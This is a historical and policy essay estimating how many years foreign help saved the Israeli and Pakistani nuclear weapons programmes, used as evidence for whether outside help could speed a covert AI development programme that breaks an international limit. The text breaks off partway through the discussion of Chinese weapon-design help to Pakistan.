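# How Help from Other States Speeds Secret Weapons Programmes, and Whether It Could Speed a Covert AI Programme

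## What counts as foreign help, and how can it save time?

A state that sets out to build nuclear weapons can do all the work itself or get part of it from abroad. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig counts nine states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had another government's help with the hardest parts of the work. A government that knowingly gives such help is a patron, and the state that gets it is the recipient. Historians know a fair amount about what the patrons provided, but it is harder to say how much sooner the recipients got the bomb as a result. The answer depends on what one counts as help and the date from which one measures.

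The question now comes up for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because researchers have begun to draft international agreements to limit its development, and a state could break such an agreement in secret. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the scale of AI training and ban research leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They name two threats to the agreement, which are countries that stay outside it and secret state-backed projects in countries that have joined. These threats could combine if an outsider lent its chips to a secret project in a member country, or if a member quietly helped a friendly state that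 never signed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO states and China sign while some states with much less ability to develop advanced AI remain outside. Those weaker states presumably have the most to gain from foreign help.

Governments have not agreed to any such limit, and the agreements reported between the United States and China do not limit what either country may train. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported an agreement on military AI in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military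 AI*.

AI developers need compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists compute, data and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress. Training produces weights, the numbers a model has learned, which anyone who holds them can copy as a file. A covert AI programme is AI development that a state hides from other states in breach of an international limit. The most capable violator Scher describes is a state with tight security and secret data centres, running a project that inspectors may not know exists. No such limit is in force yet, so evidence about how foreign help affects secret programmes has to come from other fields, mostly from nuclear weapons.

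### What a nuclear weapons programme needs

A nuclear weapons programme needs fissile material, a weapon design, and a means of delivery such as a bomber or a missile. The fissile material, which fuels the bomb, is either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in natural uranium. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, so a state using plutonium needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes enrichment and reprocessing as the most sensitive nuclear technologies because they can yield weapon-grade material, and adds that nuclear power also depends on enrichment. A state can therefore have a legitimate civilian reason for wanting an enrichment plant.

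Kroenig notes that specialists have long regarded producing fissile material as the most difficult step, and it is usually the slowest. A state has to build plants, train people to run them, and learn from many equipment failures. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried one enrichment method after another without success, and spent many billions of dollars on a weapons programme that never produced a weapon.

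Designing a weapon takes fewer people and much less plant than producing fissile material. In the "Nth Country Experiment" of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no access to secret information to work out a credible bomb design, and they succeeded (Nautilus, 2026). But a design on paper is still some way from a working weapon, and not every state can spare physicists that good. Kroenig reports the view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its weapon without Chinese blueprints. So fissile material is usually the bottleneck, but one has to check case by case.

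The main legal barrier to such help is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states that joined promised "not in any way to assist" other states in getting the bomb. The other members gave up the option of building one, kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a state is diverting civil material to weapons. Finke points out that states had never before voluntarily given an international body that much control.

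India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. North Korea joined and later announced its withdrawal, which the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate. The treaty's promise not to assist binds only governments that have made it, so Pakistan did not breach the NPT when it later became a supplier itself.

### Four kinds of help

People use "foreign help" for at least four different things, and the differences matter for timing. The one closest to the bomb is sensitive assistance. Kroenig's definition covers transfers from a capable supplier state that take any of these forms:

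- help with the design and construction of nuclear weapons
- significant quantities of weapons-grade fissile material
- help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material

A state that supplies only the key components of a plant has still given sensitive assistance. Kroenig excludes from sensitive assistance bombers and missiles, scientific exchanges, uranium prospecting, fuel services, and the construction of research and power reactors, but admits that the distinction is often unclear in practice.

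The definition depends on what crossed the border, regardless of what the supplier intended, so Kroenig's list of twelve recipients includes Japan, which France helped with reprocessing. The definition also excludes reactors, although a state without a reactor has no used fuel to reprocess. At Dimona, in Israel, France built both a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, but only the plant fits the definition. Excluding reactors may be sensible in a study of which transfers are most dangerous, but in a study of time saved it could leave out years of work.

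Civil nuclear assistance, meaning help with reactors, training or research for declared peaceful use, is far more common. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral civil agreements to argue that recipients become more likely to start and finish weapons programmes, especially when they face security threats. Kroenig found no such effect for help with reactors. Whoever is right about the average effect, civil help could save time because a state that later decides to build a bomb already has trained people and perhaps a reactor, all obtained openly.

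Illicit procurement means buying or stealing technology without the supplying state's approval. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) observed that states seeking the bomb rarely build their programmes alone, and listed firms and illicit networks beside governments as their helpers. The case of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist who helped to spread enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002, is hard to classify. If Khan acted without his government's approval, those deals were illicit procurement. Kroenig codes them as assistance by the Pakistani state, on the ground that heads of state and army chiefs actively supported them. The classification of a shipment can therefore depend on evidence about who in the government knew of it. This matters for speed because a state can send its engineers along with the equipment and keep them there until the plant works,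 which a smuggler would struggle to do.

Sheltering is when a powerful state tolerates or protects a programme that it could have punished. The idea comes from the political scientist Vipin Narang, whose *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) distinguished four ways of pursuing the bomb: sprinting for it openly, hiding the work, hedging (keeping the option open without taking it up), and "sheltered pursuit" under a major power's protection. According to *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's later book, ten states tried hiding and only South Africa succeeded, while Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb under shelter.

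A state can help a programme by protecting it from being stopped partway, even if it supplies nothing and shortens none of the programme's tasks. Iraq had no such protection in 1981, when Israel destroyed the Osiraq reactor, then the centre of the Iraqi programme.

In all three of Narang's sheltered cases, different states provided the shelter and the technology. France equipped Israel, and the United States let the programme go ahead. China equipped Pakistan, and the United States tolerated the programme because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. North Korea had enrichment technology from Pakistan and protection from China. Three cases are not many, but they are enough to show that it is risky to assume a single patron. Often two governments were involved, with different motives, and an estimate that credits one of them with the whole result will be too high.

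The nuclear record is the best available for questions like these, partly because scholars have studied it for so long. Kroenig's data cover every state in every year from 1945 to 2000, with at least two sources for each transfer. The data omit any transfers that stayed secret, and nobody knows how many there were. Kroenig judges the gap to be small because secret transfers generally come to light within a few years. That is plausible for something as bulky as a reprocessing plant, but less convincing for a set of drawings.

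### What it means to save time

Kroenig lists four ways sensitive assistance helps a recipient. Its engineers can copy a design that already works. The patron's technicians bring tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and documents do not fully convey, so the recipient makes fewer mistakes. Imported equipment can be cheaper than equipment made at home, and patrons with a strategic motive have sometimes charged little or nothing. A quick transfer can also be complete before opponents have organised any pressure against it.

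Only some of these benefits strictly save time. Cheaper plant gets the state a bomb sooner if money was holding the programme back, but otherwise it just saves the state money. Acting before foreign pressure arrives mostly changes the odds that the programme survives.

Time saved is the difference between two dates:

time saved = (date of success without the help) − (date of success with it)

The date when an aided state got the bomb is in principle on record. An analyst has to estimate when it would have got the bomb without help, usually from states that worked alone or from a model of the project. Neither method is very reliable. The states that worked alone differed from the aided ones in wealth, industry and urgency. A state refused by one patron might also have found another, turned to smugglers, or given up. If it would have given up, the help saved no definite number of years, because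 the state would never have got the bomb without it.

Even the recorded dates are disputable. Kroenig dates acquisition to a state's first nuclear explosion or, if the state did not test at once, to its first assembly of a deliverable weapon. Analysts believe that Pakistan assembled a weapon in 1990, but it did not test one until 1998. The start date is also unclear, because Kroenig records sensitive assistance to Pakistan first from France in 1974 and then from China starting in 1981.

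Suppose, for illustration, that a similar state working alone would have needed 18 years. If we count from 1981 to 1990, Pakistan took nine years, and foreign help seems to have saved nine. If we count from 1981 to the 1998 test, it took 17 years, and help seems to have saved only one. Starting the count in 1974 gives 16 years to 1990, a saving of two, and 24 years to the test, in which case help appears to have delayed Pakistan by six years.

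The help is the same in each of these calculations. Pakistan's decision to hold off testing was not a technical failure, but the delay inflates two of the results. Starting from 1981 also leaves out any work Pakistan had already done by then, while the 18 years in the imaginary comparison include everything from the first day. A fair estimate has to use the same starting and finishing events for the real and imaginary programmes.

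### Which task sets the finishing date

The value of help also depends on which task it shortens. The longest chain of dependent steps in a project, called its critical path, sets the earliest date the project can finish. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, applied this idea to a first small batch of weapons. They broke the project into tasks from ore refining to final assembly, estimated the time, labour, energy and money each would take at normal and at hurried pace, and calculated the earliest possible finish. They then recalculated it with some steps skipped, as when a state obtains stolen highly enriched uranium. The difference between two such finish dates is an estimate of the time saved.

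In a hypothetical programme with only two tasks, producing fissile material takes eight years and designing the weapon takes four. Both tasks start on the same day, and the weapon is ready when the slower one is finished.

| Help received | Fissile material | Design | Weapon ready after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 4 years | 8 years | – |
| Design work halved | 8 years | 2 years | 8 years | 0 |
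| Fissile work halved | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Fissile material supplied ready-made | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Fissile material supplied and design work halved | 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |

Halving the fissile work saves four years, but halving the design work saves nothing, because the finished design has to wait for the material. If a patron supplies the material itself, the recipient still saves only four years, because design is now the slower task. A blueprint that halves the design work would then save two more years. The time saved by one form of help therefore depends on what else the recipient has, and it makes little sense to ask what a weapon design is worth in general.

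Real programmes are more complicated than this, mostly in ways that make help off the critical path somewhat more useful than the table implies. If the same scarce physicists work on both the design and the fissile material, receiving a design frees them to work on the material and may speed up that work. Harney and colleagues similarly let their imaginary state finish sooner by moving resources to its critical tasks. A spare design is also insurance for a state that cannot tell in advance which task will go wrong.

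Researchers do not yet agree on the critical path for AI. Scher notes that it is not publicly known how much compute holds back frontier AI research. Chips from a patron state might shorten a covert programme by years, or they might save no time because the programme was waiting for something else.

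## How much time did French help save Israel?

France supplied Israel with a reactor, a reprocessing plant and engineers to build both. Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967, about ten years after the two countries signed their agreements. How much time this help saved depends on when each supply arrived and whether the rest of the programme was held up until it came.

Declassified papers cover Norway's sale of heavy water to Israel and the American inspections of the site. The French contracts remain secret, so the history of the negotiations relies largely on participants' memories decades later. In 1993 the historian Avner Cohen interviewed Bertrand Goldschmidt and André Finkelstein, who had both handled international affairs at the French Atomic Energy Commission. Goldschmidt often said he had forgotten, which Cohen took to mean that he was choosing not to remember, according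 to the Wilson Center's *Bertrand Goldschmidt*. Accounts of the first devices also rely on testimony, because Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

### From a small reactor to Dimona

French and Israeli scientists were already working together in the early 1950s, and some of the help came from Israel. In *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt by Avner Cohen* (Cohen 1993), Goldschmidt said that the French commission paid about 60 million old francs for an Israeli method of treating low-grade uranium ore. The method was not much of a secret, since the Americans published the same one in 1955.

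That year David Ben-Gurion returned as Israel's prime minister and asked Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry, to find out whether Israel could build a nuclear weapons programme. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes a disagreement about how to do it. Ernst David Bergmann, who chaired Israel's atomic energy commission, argued for self-reliance. Peres thought that Israel could not spend its resources redeveloping what already existed, and that it needed one foreign supplier for as much of the programme as possible.

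Even Bergmann's version of self-reliance involved imports. In July 1956 he asked the United States for help with a 10-megawatt reactor and for 10 tons of heavy water. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so its owner needs no enrichment plant. Because such a reactor also produces plutonium, the Americans insisted on safeguards, which are checks that the reactor and its products stay in peaceful use. The safeguards were strict, and Israel dropped the request.

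In September 1956 Peres and Bergmann met the heads of the French commission in Paris. Goldschmidt, who was there, recalled that the Israelis asked for help towards something like a nuclear capability. The two sides agreed in principle on a small research reactor. French leaders approved the deal a month later at Sèvres, where France, Britain and Israel were secretly planning to attack Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. This first deal did not include a reprocessing plant.

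The Suez attack ended in withdrawal under American and Soviet pressure. France was humiliated, and its government became much more determined to have its own bomb, which made it easier for Peres to say what Israel really wanted. Over the next year, the planned reactor grew from a small one into a large plutonium-producing one, roughly comparable in scale to the French reactor G-1 at Marcoule.

The reprocessing plant was harder to get. Francis Perrin, the commission's high commissioner, had been happy to help Israel with atomic energy in general, but by Goldschmidt's account he hesitated for days or weeks over a plutonium plant before he signed. Peres obtained the agreements in the autumn of 1957 from a French government that had just lost a confidence vote, and the document was backdated by a day. The Center for Israel Education dates the signature to 30 September, while Cohen and Burr give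 both 3 October and 30 October, but a difference of a few weeks does not affect an estimate in years.

Israel had taken two years just to find a patron. In *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993), Finkelstein said that the second year was lost mostly to the French administration's inability to make decisions. He also remembered that Prime Minister Guy Mollet wanted a very high price for the reactor, and that Israel had to buy two dilapidated French ships as part of the payment. France clearly charged more than some other patrons did, and Israel was mostly paying for time and skill.

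### Construction and supplies

Work at Dimona, in the Negev desert, began around the start of 1958. The French did the design calculations for the reactor, as Dimona's director, Manes Pratt, told American inspectors in 1961. He also said that Israel had chosen natural uranium as the fuel because it wanted to produce as much as possible within its own borders. Israel was evidently preparing in case foreign suppliers stopped. *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021) bases much of its model of the reactor on the inspectors' report.

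French firms did much of the building. The Nuclear Museum repeats an allegation that as many as 2,500 French people were living in Dimona by the end of the 1950s. The reactor started up in 1963, and Israel told the Americans that the French team would hand it over by mid-January 1964. Its official power was 26 megawatts, but Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume it ran at about 40 from the start, which would have yielded about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year.

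The heavy water came from Norway. When Israel first asked for it in early 1956, Norway said it could supply none before the end of 1960. The Norwegian company Noratom then found a quicker source in Britain, which had bought Norwegian heavy water for its own weapons programme and no longer needed all of it. Noratom bought back the surplus and sold it to Israel. Norway and Israel concluded the sale of 20 tons on 25 February 1959. The water left directly from a British port in two loads of 10 tons each, according to JTA's *Reports of 1950s Israeli nuke deal prove tricky for British government*.

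Israel promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes and gave Norway the right to inspect. Some Norwegian officials had doubts. Freytag's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway* describes a document in which Hans Engen, a senior foreign ministry official, asked why Israel was willing to pay twice the American price. Norwegian officials seem to have suspected more than they knew, so it is hard to call Norway a patron in the full sense.

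Uranium was easier to find. Goldschmidt remembered that France lent Israel a first 40 tons, for peaceful use only, and promised to sell it more. The Wisconsin Project's *Heavy Water Cheaters* lists Argentina, South Africa, Israel's own phosphate deposits and French-controlled mines in Africa as likely early sources. Israel secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020). By Goldschmidt's account, the French learned around 1964 that Israel was looking for uranium without telling them, and they stopped supplying it.

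### De Gaulle's partial withdrawal

Charles de Gaulle came to power in France in 1958, when construction had only just begun, but he did not move against the project until 1960. Goldschmidt suspected that Jacques Soustelle, the strongly pro-Israeli minister in charge of atomic energy, had kept the project from him. That year the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told de Gaulle that he had to stop the plutonium plant. De Gaulle agreed to finish the reactor but ordered French work on the plant to stop.

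Israel still got the plant, through a separate contract with Saint-Gobain, the French company that had built France's own reprocessing plant at Marcoule. The Jewish Virtual Library reports that Saint-Gobain kept to the contract after the French government had officially left the project. The company finished the underground plant in about 1965, after some delays, and handed it over to the Israelis.

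Finkelstein recalled that Ertaud, who ran one of the companies involved, told him Paris had ordered the company to dismiss all its staff. It did so, and the same day the Israelis set up another company and hired the same people to finish the job. The story is second-hand and perhaps a little too neat, but it fits what happened. Finkelstein thought that de Gaulle probably knew the work would continue and mainly needed an official position that would appease the Arab governments while he sought peace in Algeria.

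If Finkelstein was right, France kept giving sensitive assistance after 1960 while denying it, but if de Gaulle really was deceived, Saint-Gobain's later work looks more like illicit procurement. The distinction made little difference to the timetable, because Saint-Gobain was building the same plant either way.

De Gaulle's order may still have delayed Israel. In December 1960 American intelligence expected Israel to have weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, and possibly as early as 1962. Production began in 1966. Some of that gap was probably ordinary delay, and the Americans had made their forecast only months after learning that Dimona existed. The reprocessing plant offers better evidence, because it was ready a year or two after the reactor. If the two would otherwise have been finished together, the order delayed Israel by at most about two years.

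Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, write that Israel assembled two or three devices on the eve of the June 1967 war. The main source is Yitzhak Yaakov, who oversaw weapons development for the Israeli military. Cohen published his interviews with Yaakov in 2017, after Yaakov's death. Elie Geisler, who had trained at Dimona as a radiation-safety officer, later recalled that during the same crisis he guarded what he believed was Israel's first plutonium core (*'I'd stand in this small room, stare at the object with awe'*, The Times of Israel). The two recollections support each other, although both reached the public through Cohen.

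### Which supplies were on the critical path?

The reactor was running by the end of 1963, but the reprocessing plant was not ready until about 1965, so the programme had to wait for the plant. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think that each load of fuel spent only about three months in the reactor, so the reactor could probably have started a year later and still supplied the plant on time. But Israel would have needed much longer than a year to design and build such a reactor itself, so most of the French help with the reactor was on the critical path too.

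Dimona could not run without heavy water, and Israel's own process made only small amounts. But Israel secured its 20 tons more than four years before the reactor started. Even if Norway had delivered at the end of 1960, as it first proposed, the heavy water would have arrived with more than two years to spare. Getting it through Britain instead therefore saved no time, except perhaps by making Israel more confident about spending so much on the reactor.

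The French uranium loan was also more a convenience than a saving of years, because several sellers were available. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin estimate that the reactor used about 27 tons a year in its early period, so the 40 tons on loan would have lasted roughly 18 months. After that Israel needed uranium from elsewhere, and it had already found some in Argentina.

It is less clear whether the weapon design ever delayed the programme. According to Dombe (2017), in *The Wilson Institute Reveals how Israel Developed its First Nuclear Device*, the arms developer Rafael and the defence ministry were responsible for the device, and Yaakov's account of its development covers 1965 to 1967. Plutonium production began in the middle of that period. The designers may have finished just in time to use the plutonium, or some months after it was ready, but the delay cannot have been much longer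 than a year.

### French test data and missiles

If Israel did have the plutonium before the design was ready, help with the design would have saved time, and there have long been rumours of such help. France exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960. The Nuclear Museum mentions speculation that Israeli scientists were there, and others have supposed that France shared its test results.

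Neither of Cohen's French witnesses supported this. Goldschmidt knew nothing about any Israelis at the test and thought such things impossible once de Gaulle was in power. Finkelstein did not believe it either, though he was not certain, and he remembered a few Israeli scientists working on explosives at an institute in eastern France. According to a document from the time, the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, told the British ambassador in November 1960 that France might be giving Israel the know-how for crude atomic bombs. But Herter was passing on unconfirmed reports, so his remark is evidence only that a transfer was suspected.

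Goldschmidt asked how Israel had got a design without ever testing one. He suggested a secret arrangement with the Americans, but admitted that he was inventing it. If he had known that France supplied the design, he probably would not have needed to guess. But he may have been protecting a secret, or the army may have had dealings that he never heard about.

Even if the rumours are true, the time saved was probably small. The first French test results existed by 1960, six years before Israel had plutonium for a weapon. Test data would have helped most by making Israel more confident in a weapon that it did not intend to test. Without the data, Israeli designers might have finished their work after the plutonium was ready, and that delay is the most time the data could have saved. A delay of a year or two is conceivable, but nothing in the testimony suggests one.

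France's help with missiles is better established. By early 1965 Israel had secretly contracted with a French aviation company (Dassault) to develop and produce a two-stage ballistic missile that could carry a nuclear warhead, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. This help did not affect the date of the first devices, because the plan that Yaakov described did not need a missile. Commandos and the air force would have carried a device to a site in the Sinai desert and set it off there as a demonstration.

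A device of this kind was arguably not yet a proper weapon. If the programme counts as finished only when it has a warhead on a missile that can reach an enemy capital, Dassault's work may well have saved years. But that time would have been saved in building a more advanced arsenal rather than the first bomb.

### What could Israel have done alone?

Suppose the French government had fallen a few days earlier in 1957 and its successor had refused to sign. At that point Israel had good scientists but had never operated a reactor. Its first was a 1-megawatt research reactor at Soreq, which an American company designed and installed under the Atoms for Peace programme. Even with that company in charge, this very small reactor took about two and a half years, from the start of construction in January 1958 to start-up in June 1960.

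Henry Gomberg, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan who visited Israel in late 1960, rated Israeli ability more highly. He believed that the Israelis could build and run a nuclear plant of up to 200 megawatts, about five times the likely power of Dimona. But by then they had been working with the French for three years, so his assessment is weak evidence of what they could do in 1957, before that training.

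Israel's plutonium chemistry was probably further behind. During Gomberg's visit, someone at the Weizmann Institute mentioned that one of its laboratories expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium, which is far short of running a plant that separates several kilograms a year from highly radioactive fuel.

American inspectors who visited in January 1964 thought Israel could close this gap quickly. They estimated that, once it decided to go ahead, Israel would need two or three years to build a reprocessing plant and make its first device without outside help. They did not know that Saint-Gobain was already building a plant underground. If they were right, Israel could have started a plant from scratch in early 1964 and had a device by 1966 or early 1967, sooner than it did with the French plant already under way. The estimate was probably too short, though it is also possible that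 Israel was in no hurry.

France began construction at Marcoule in 1954 and probably had 15 to 25 kilograms of plutonium about five years later, by mid-1959, according to a declassified CIA assessment. Dimona took about eight years from the start of construction to the first plutonium, even though French firms were building it and France had just done the same at home. A state that receives help does not necessarily work as fast as its patron, and Israel would presumably have been slower still without French help.

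The table compares the actual programme with two imaginary ones. In both, the French deal collapses in the autumn of 1957. Israel's leaders keep trying and find the money, Norway still sells the heavy water, and uranium is available, but no other state supplies a large reactor or a reprocessing plant.

| Stage | With French help | Alone, if things go well | Alone, if things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
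| Work on the reactor begins | early 1958 | mid-1961 | mid-1963 |
| Reactor running | end of 1963 | mid-1967 | mid-1972 |
| Reprocessing plant ready | 1965 | 1968 | 1974 |
| Plutonium production begins | 1966 | 1969 | 1975 |
| First devices | 1967 | 1970 | 1976 |
| Time saved by French help | – | about 3 years | about 9 years |

In the favourable case, Israeli engineers run the small reactor at Soreq for a year before starting to build a large one of their own design. Construction takes six years, as it did at Dimona, and their chemists have the reprocessing plant ready within a year of the reactor. In the unfavourable case, the engineers need three years at Soreq before they can start, construction takes nine years, and the chemists need another two years to make the plant work. Both cases allow a year between the completed plant and the first plutonium, and another year before the first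 devices, which is roughly what happened.

On these assumptions, French help saved Israel between three and nine years. The saving would be as low as three years only if Israel, a small country with little heavy industry, could have built its first large reactor as quickly as French firms built Dimona, so the true figure is probably more than three years.

France's own programme provides a rough check on this. France created its atomic energy commission in 1945 and tested a bomb a little over 14 years later. At that pace, Israel would have had a device in late 1969, counting from Ben-Gurion's decision in 1955, or in early 1972, counting from the autumn of 1957. Those dates are between two and five years later than when it actually had one. France had far more industry than Israel, and its chemist Goldschmidt had worked on the American wartime bomb project. It also had foreign help. Goldschmidt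 thought the French programme would have lost three years without Norwegian heavy water. On the other hand, France spent much of that period undecided about whether it wanted a bomb, and Israel could read what other countries had published by 1955. These differences do not exactly offset one another, but they make a saving of less than three years look unlikely.

The saving also depends on when Israel would have started without French help. If it had followed Bergmann and never looked for a patron, it could have started in 1955 and used the two years Peres spent negotiating. That could reduce the saving by up to two years at both ends of the range.

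### Could Israel have built the bomb without France?

Peres's view comes close to saying that Israel would never have got the bomb without France, which would make the question of how much time French help saved irrelevant. But Cohen and Burr cite his own memoirs for this view, and he had a motive to see the deal he negotiated as indispensable.

That claim seems too strong as a statement about technical ability. Israel had competent scientists and access to uranium, and Norway was willing to sell heavy water. Cohen and Burr think Norway may have been the fallback if the French deal failed. Israel could also have accepted the 10-megawatt American reactor with its safeguards and then broken its promise, as it did with the Norwegian heavy water. A reactor of that size would have produced perhaps a quarter as much plutonium as Dimona, and American inspectors would have been harder to evade than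 Norwegian ones. Still, these routes were possible, and a determined state could have mastered plutonium chemistry in ten or fifteen years.

The political version of the claim is harder to dismiss. The United States discovered Dimona in 1960, and Cohen and Burr argue that if it had done so a year or two earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project at the start. An unaided programme would have had fewer foreign suppliers for Washington to pressure, but it would have been vulnerable for much longer. When President Kennedy pressed Israel hardest, in 1963, the Dimona reactor was almost finished, whereas in the table's unfavourable case Israel would only just have begun to dig. A government can give up a building site much more easily than a working reactor, especially if it depends on aid from the country asking.

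The cost could also have stopped the programme. In December 1960, American estimates of Dimona's cost ranged from under $50 million to $200 million, and a slower project with more mistakes might have cost more. Bergmann's colleagues would have had to defend that spending every year with little to show for it.

The estimate of three to nine years therefore applies only if Israel would have finished the programme without help, and the surviving documents do not show whether it would have. The more likely it is that American pressure in the 1960s would have stopped an unaided programme, the less France's contribution can be measured in time saved.

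## How much time did Chinese help save Pakistan?

Pakistan drew on three foreign sources to build its bomb. A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pakistani agents bought parts from Western firms. By most accounts, the Chinese government gave Pakistan a weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Only China was a patron, since the Western governments had not agreed to the other two transfers.

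Enrichment was the slowest part of the work, and Khan's drawings helped Pakistan more with it than China did. Chinese help probably brought the first weapon forward by four years at most, and perhaps not at all, but it may have saved more time in building a reliable arsenal.

### The French plant

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto decided to seek the bomb in January 1972, a few weeks after Pakistan lost a war to India. Pakistan first planned to use plutonium. It already had a Canadian-built power reactor near Karachi, whose used fuel contained plutonium, and it asked France for a reprocessing plant to extract it.

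Feroz Hassan Khan (2012) tells this story from the Pakistani side in *Eating Grass*. He is a retired officer who was a director in the secretariat of Pakistan's nuclear command. Pakistan pressed France harder after India's nuclear test of 1974. France asked for safeguards and extra payments, and Pakistan agreed to both, but the United States was meanwhile using warnings and offers of nuclear technology to get France to pull out. In July 1977 the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, wrote that the French wanted to leave the contract and were already stalling, according to a memorandum released by the National Security Archive (2004), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents.

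France ended the deal in 1978. Pakistan's negotiators had guessed that it would and kept the talks going to learn as much as they could. Feroz Khan estimates that Pakistan had about 95 percent of the plant's blueprints by the time the French consultants went home.

Whether the cancellation delayed Pakistan depends on what it would have done with the Karachi fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. Feroz Khan cites a CIA assessment that this fuel held enough plutonium for thirty or more bombs. With a finished French plant, a government willing to break its promises could perhaps have had plutonium weapons in the early 1980s. Pakistani scientists told Feroz Khan that nobody ever planned to do this, though one would expect them to say so whether or not it was true. In 1981 an IAEA report raised the possibility that Pakistan had diverted some plutonium from Karachi, according to the Wilson Center's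 *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, but the agency's director later certified that it had not.

Pakistan went on to build its own small reprocessing laboratory, New Labs, in a building designed by a Belgian firm, but it then had no uninspected fuel to reprocess there. Its Khushab reactor, built to make plutonium for weapons, began operating only in 1998, according to *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan* (Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman, 2009). New Labs was therefore ready years before the reactor, the reverse of the order in Israel. The French blueprints may well have saved work at New Labs, but they did not help Pakistan get its first bomb any sooner.

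### Stolen designs and bought parts

In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands on centrifuges for Urenco, a European enrichment company. The Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) recounts how he took the designs home and used them to build Pakistan's programme. Khan later sold the technology to Iran. The copying was so exact that a former Urenco engineer who inspected the Iranian machines some thirty years afterwards found their parts identical, to the millimetre, to the ones he remembered.

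Few people outside Pakistan noticed the uranium programme at first. Henry Kissinger, Vance's predecessor, met Bhutto twice in 1976 and worried about the French plant, but enrichment was not yet an American concern. Feroz Khan thinks the fuss over plutonium helped hide the uranium programme. Pakistani engineers enriched their first small quantity of uranium in 1978, the year France withdrew.

Even with centrifuge drawings, Pakistan needed special metals and electrical equipment to make thousands of the machines, and it bought much of this abroad. American diplomatic cables from 1981 and 1982, described by the Wilson Center, record attempted and completed purchases from suppliers in Belgium, Finland, Japan, Sweden and Turkey. The United States and Britain had begun a secret diplomatic campaign against such purchases in the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2011). American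 officials believed that export controls could delay Pakistan but not stop it, so the controls presumably offset some of the time the theft had saved.

The enrichment plant at Kahuta also had troubles. An earthquake wrecked many of its centrifuges in the early 1980s. About 1,000 were running in 1984, when Pakistan announced that it could make low-enriched uranium, but the Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that serious start-up problems delayed full production. In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, told the White House that Pakistan had got over an important hurdle and was enriching uranium highly enough for one or more bombs.

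Khan came home at the end of 1975, and Pakistan took about ten years to get from stolen centrifuge drawings to bomb fuel. European engineers, with far stronger industries behind them, had been developing centrifuges since the 1950s. Without the drawings, Pakistan might have needed another five to ten years. This estimate is little better than a guess, but even five years is more than China can plausibly have saved Pakistan on its first weapon.

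The rest of the bomb was ready before the fuel. In March 1983 Pakistani scientists carried out their first "cold test", setting off a complete bomb assembly without a core of bomb fuel. In June 1981, State Department analysts thought that Pakistan could probably already build a workable device, but that Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough fuel for a test before 1983. They were right that fuel production was holding Pakistan up, but their estimate of when Kahuta would produce enough was about three years too early.

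### Evidence for the weapon design

China and Pakistan were both hostile to India and had been close since the 1960s. In a January 1983 estimate, the CIA reported that China had agreed verbally in 1974 to help Pakistan towards a nuclear explosion, and had made a more hedged commitment in 1976 to provide weapons technology. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) reproduces the estimate, with large parts blacked out.

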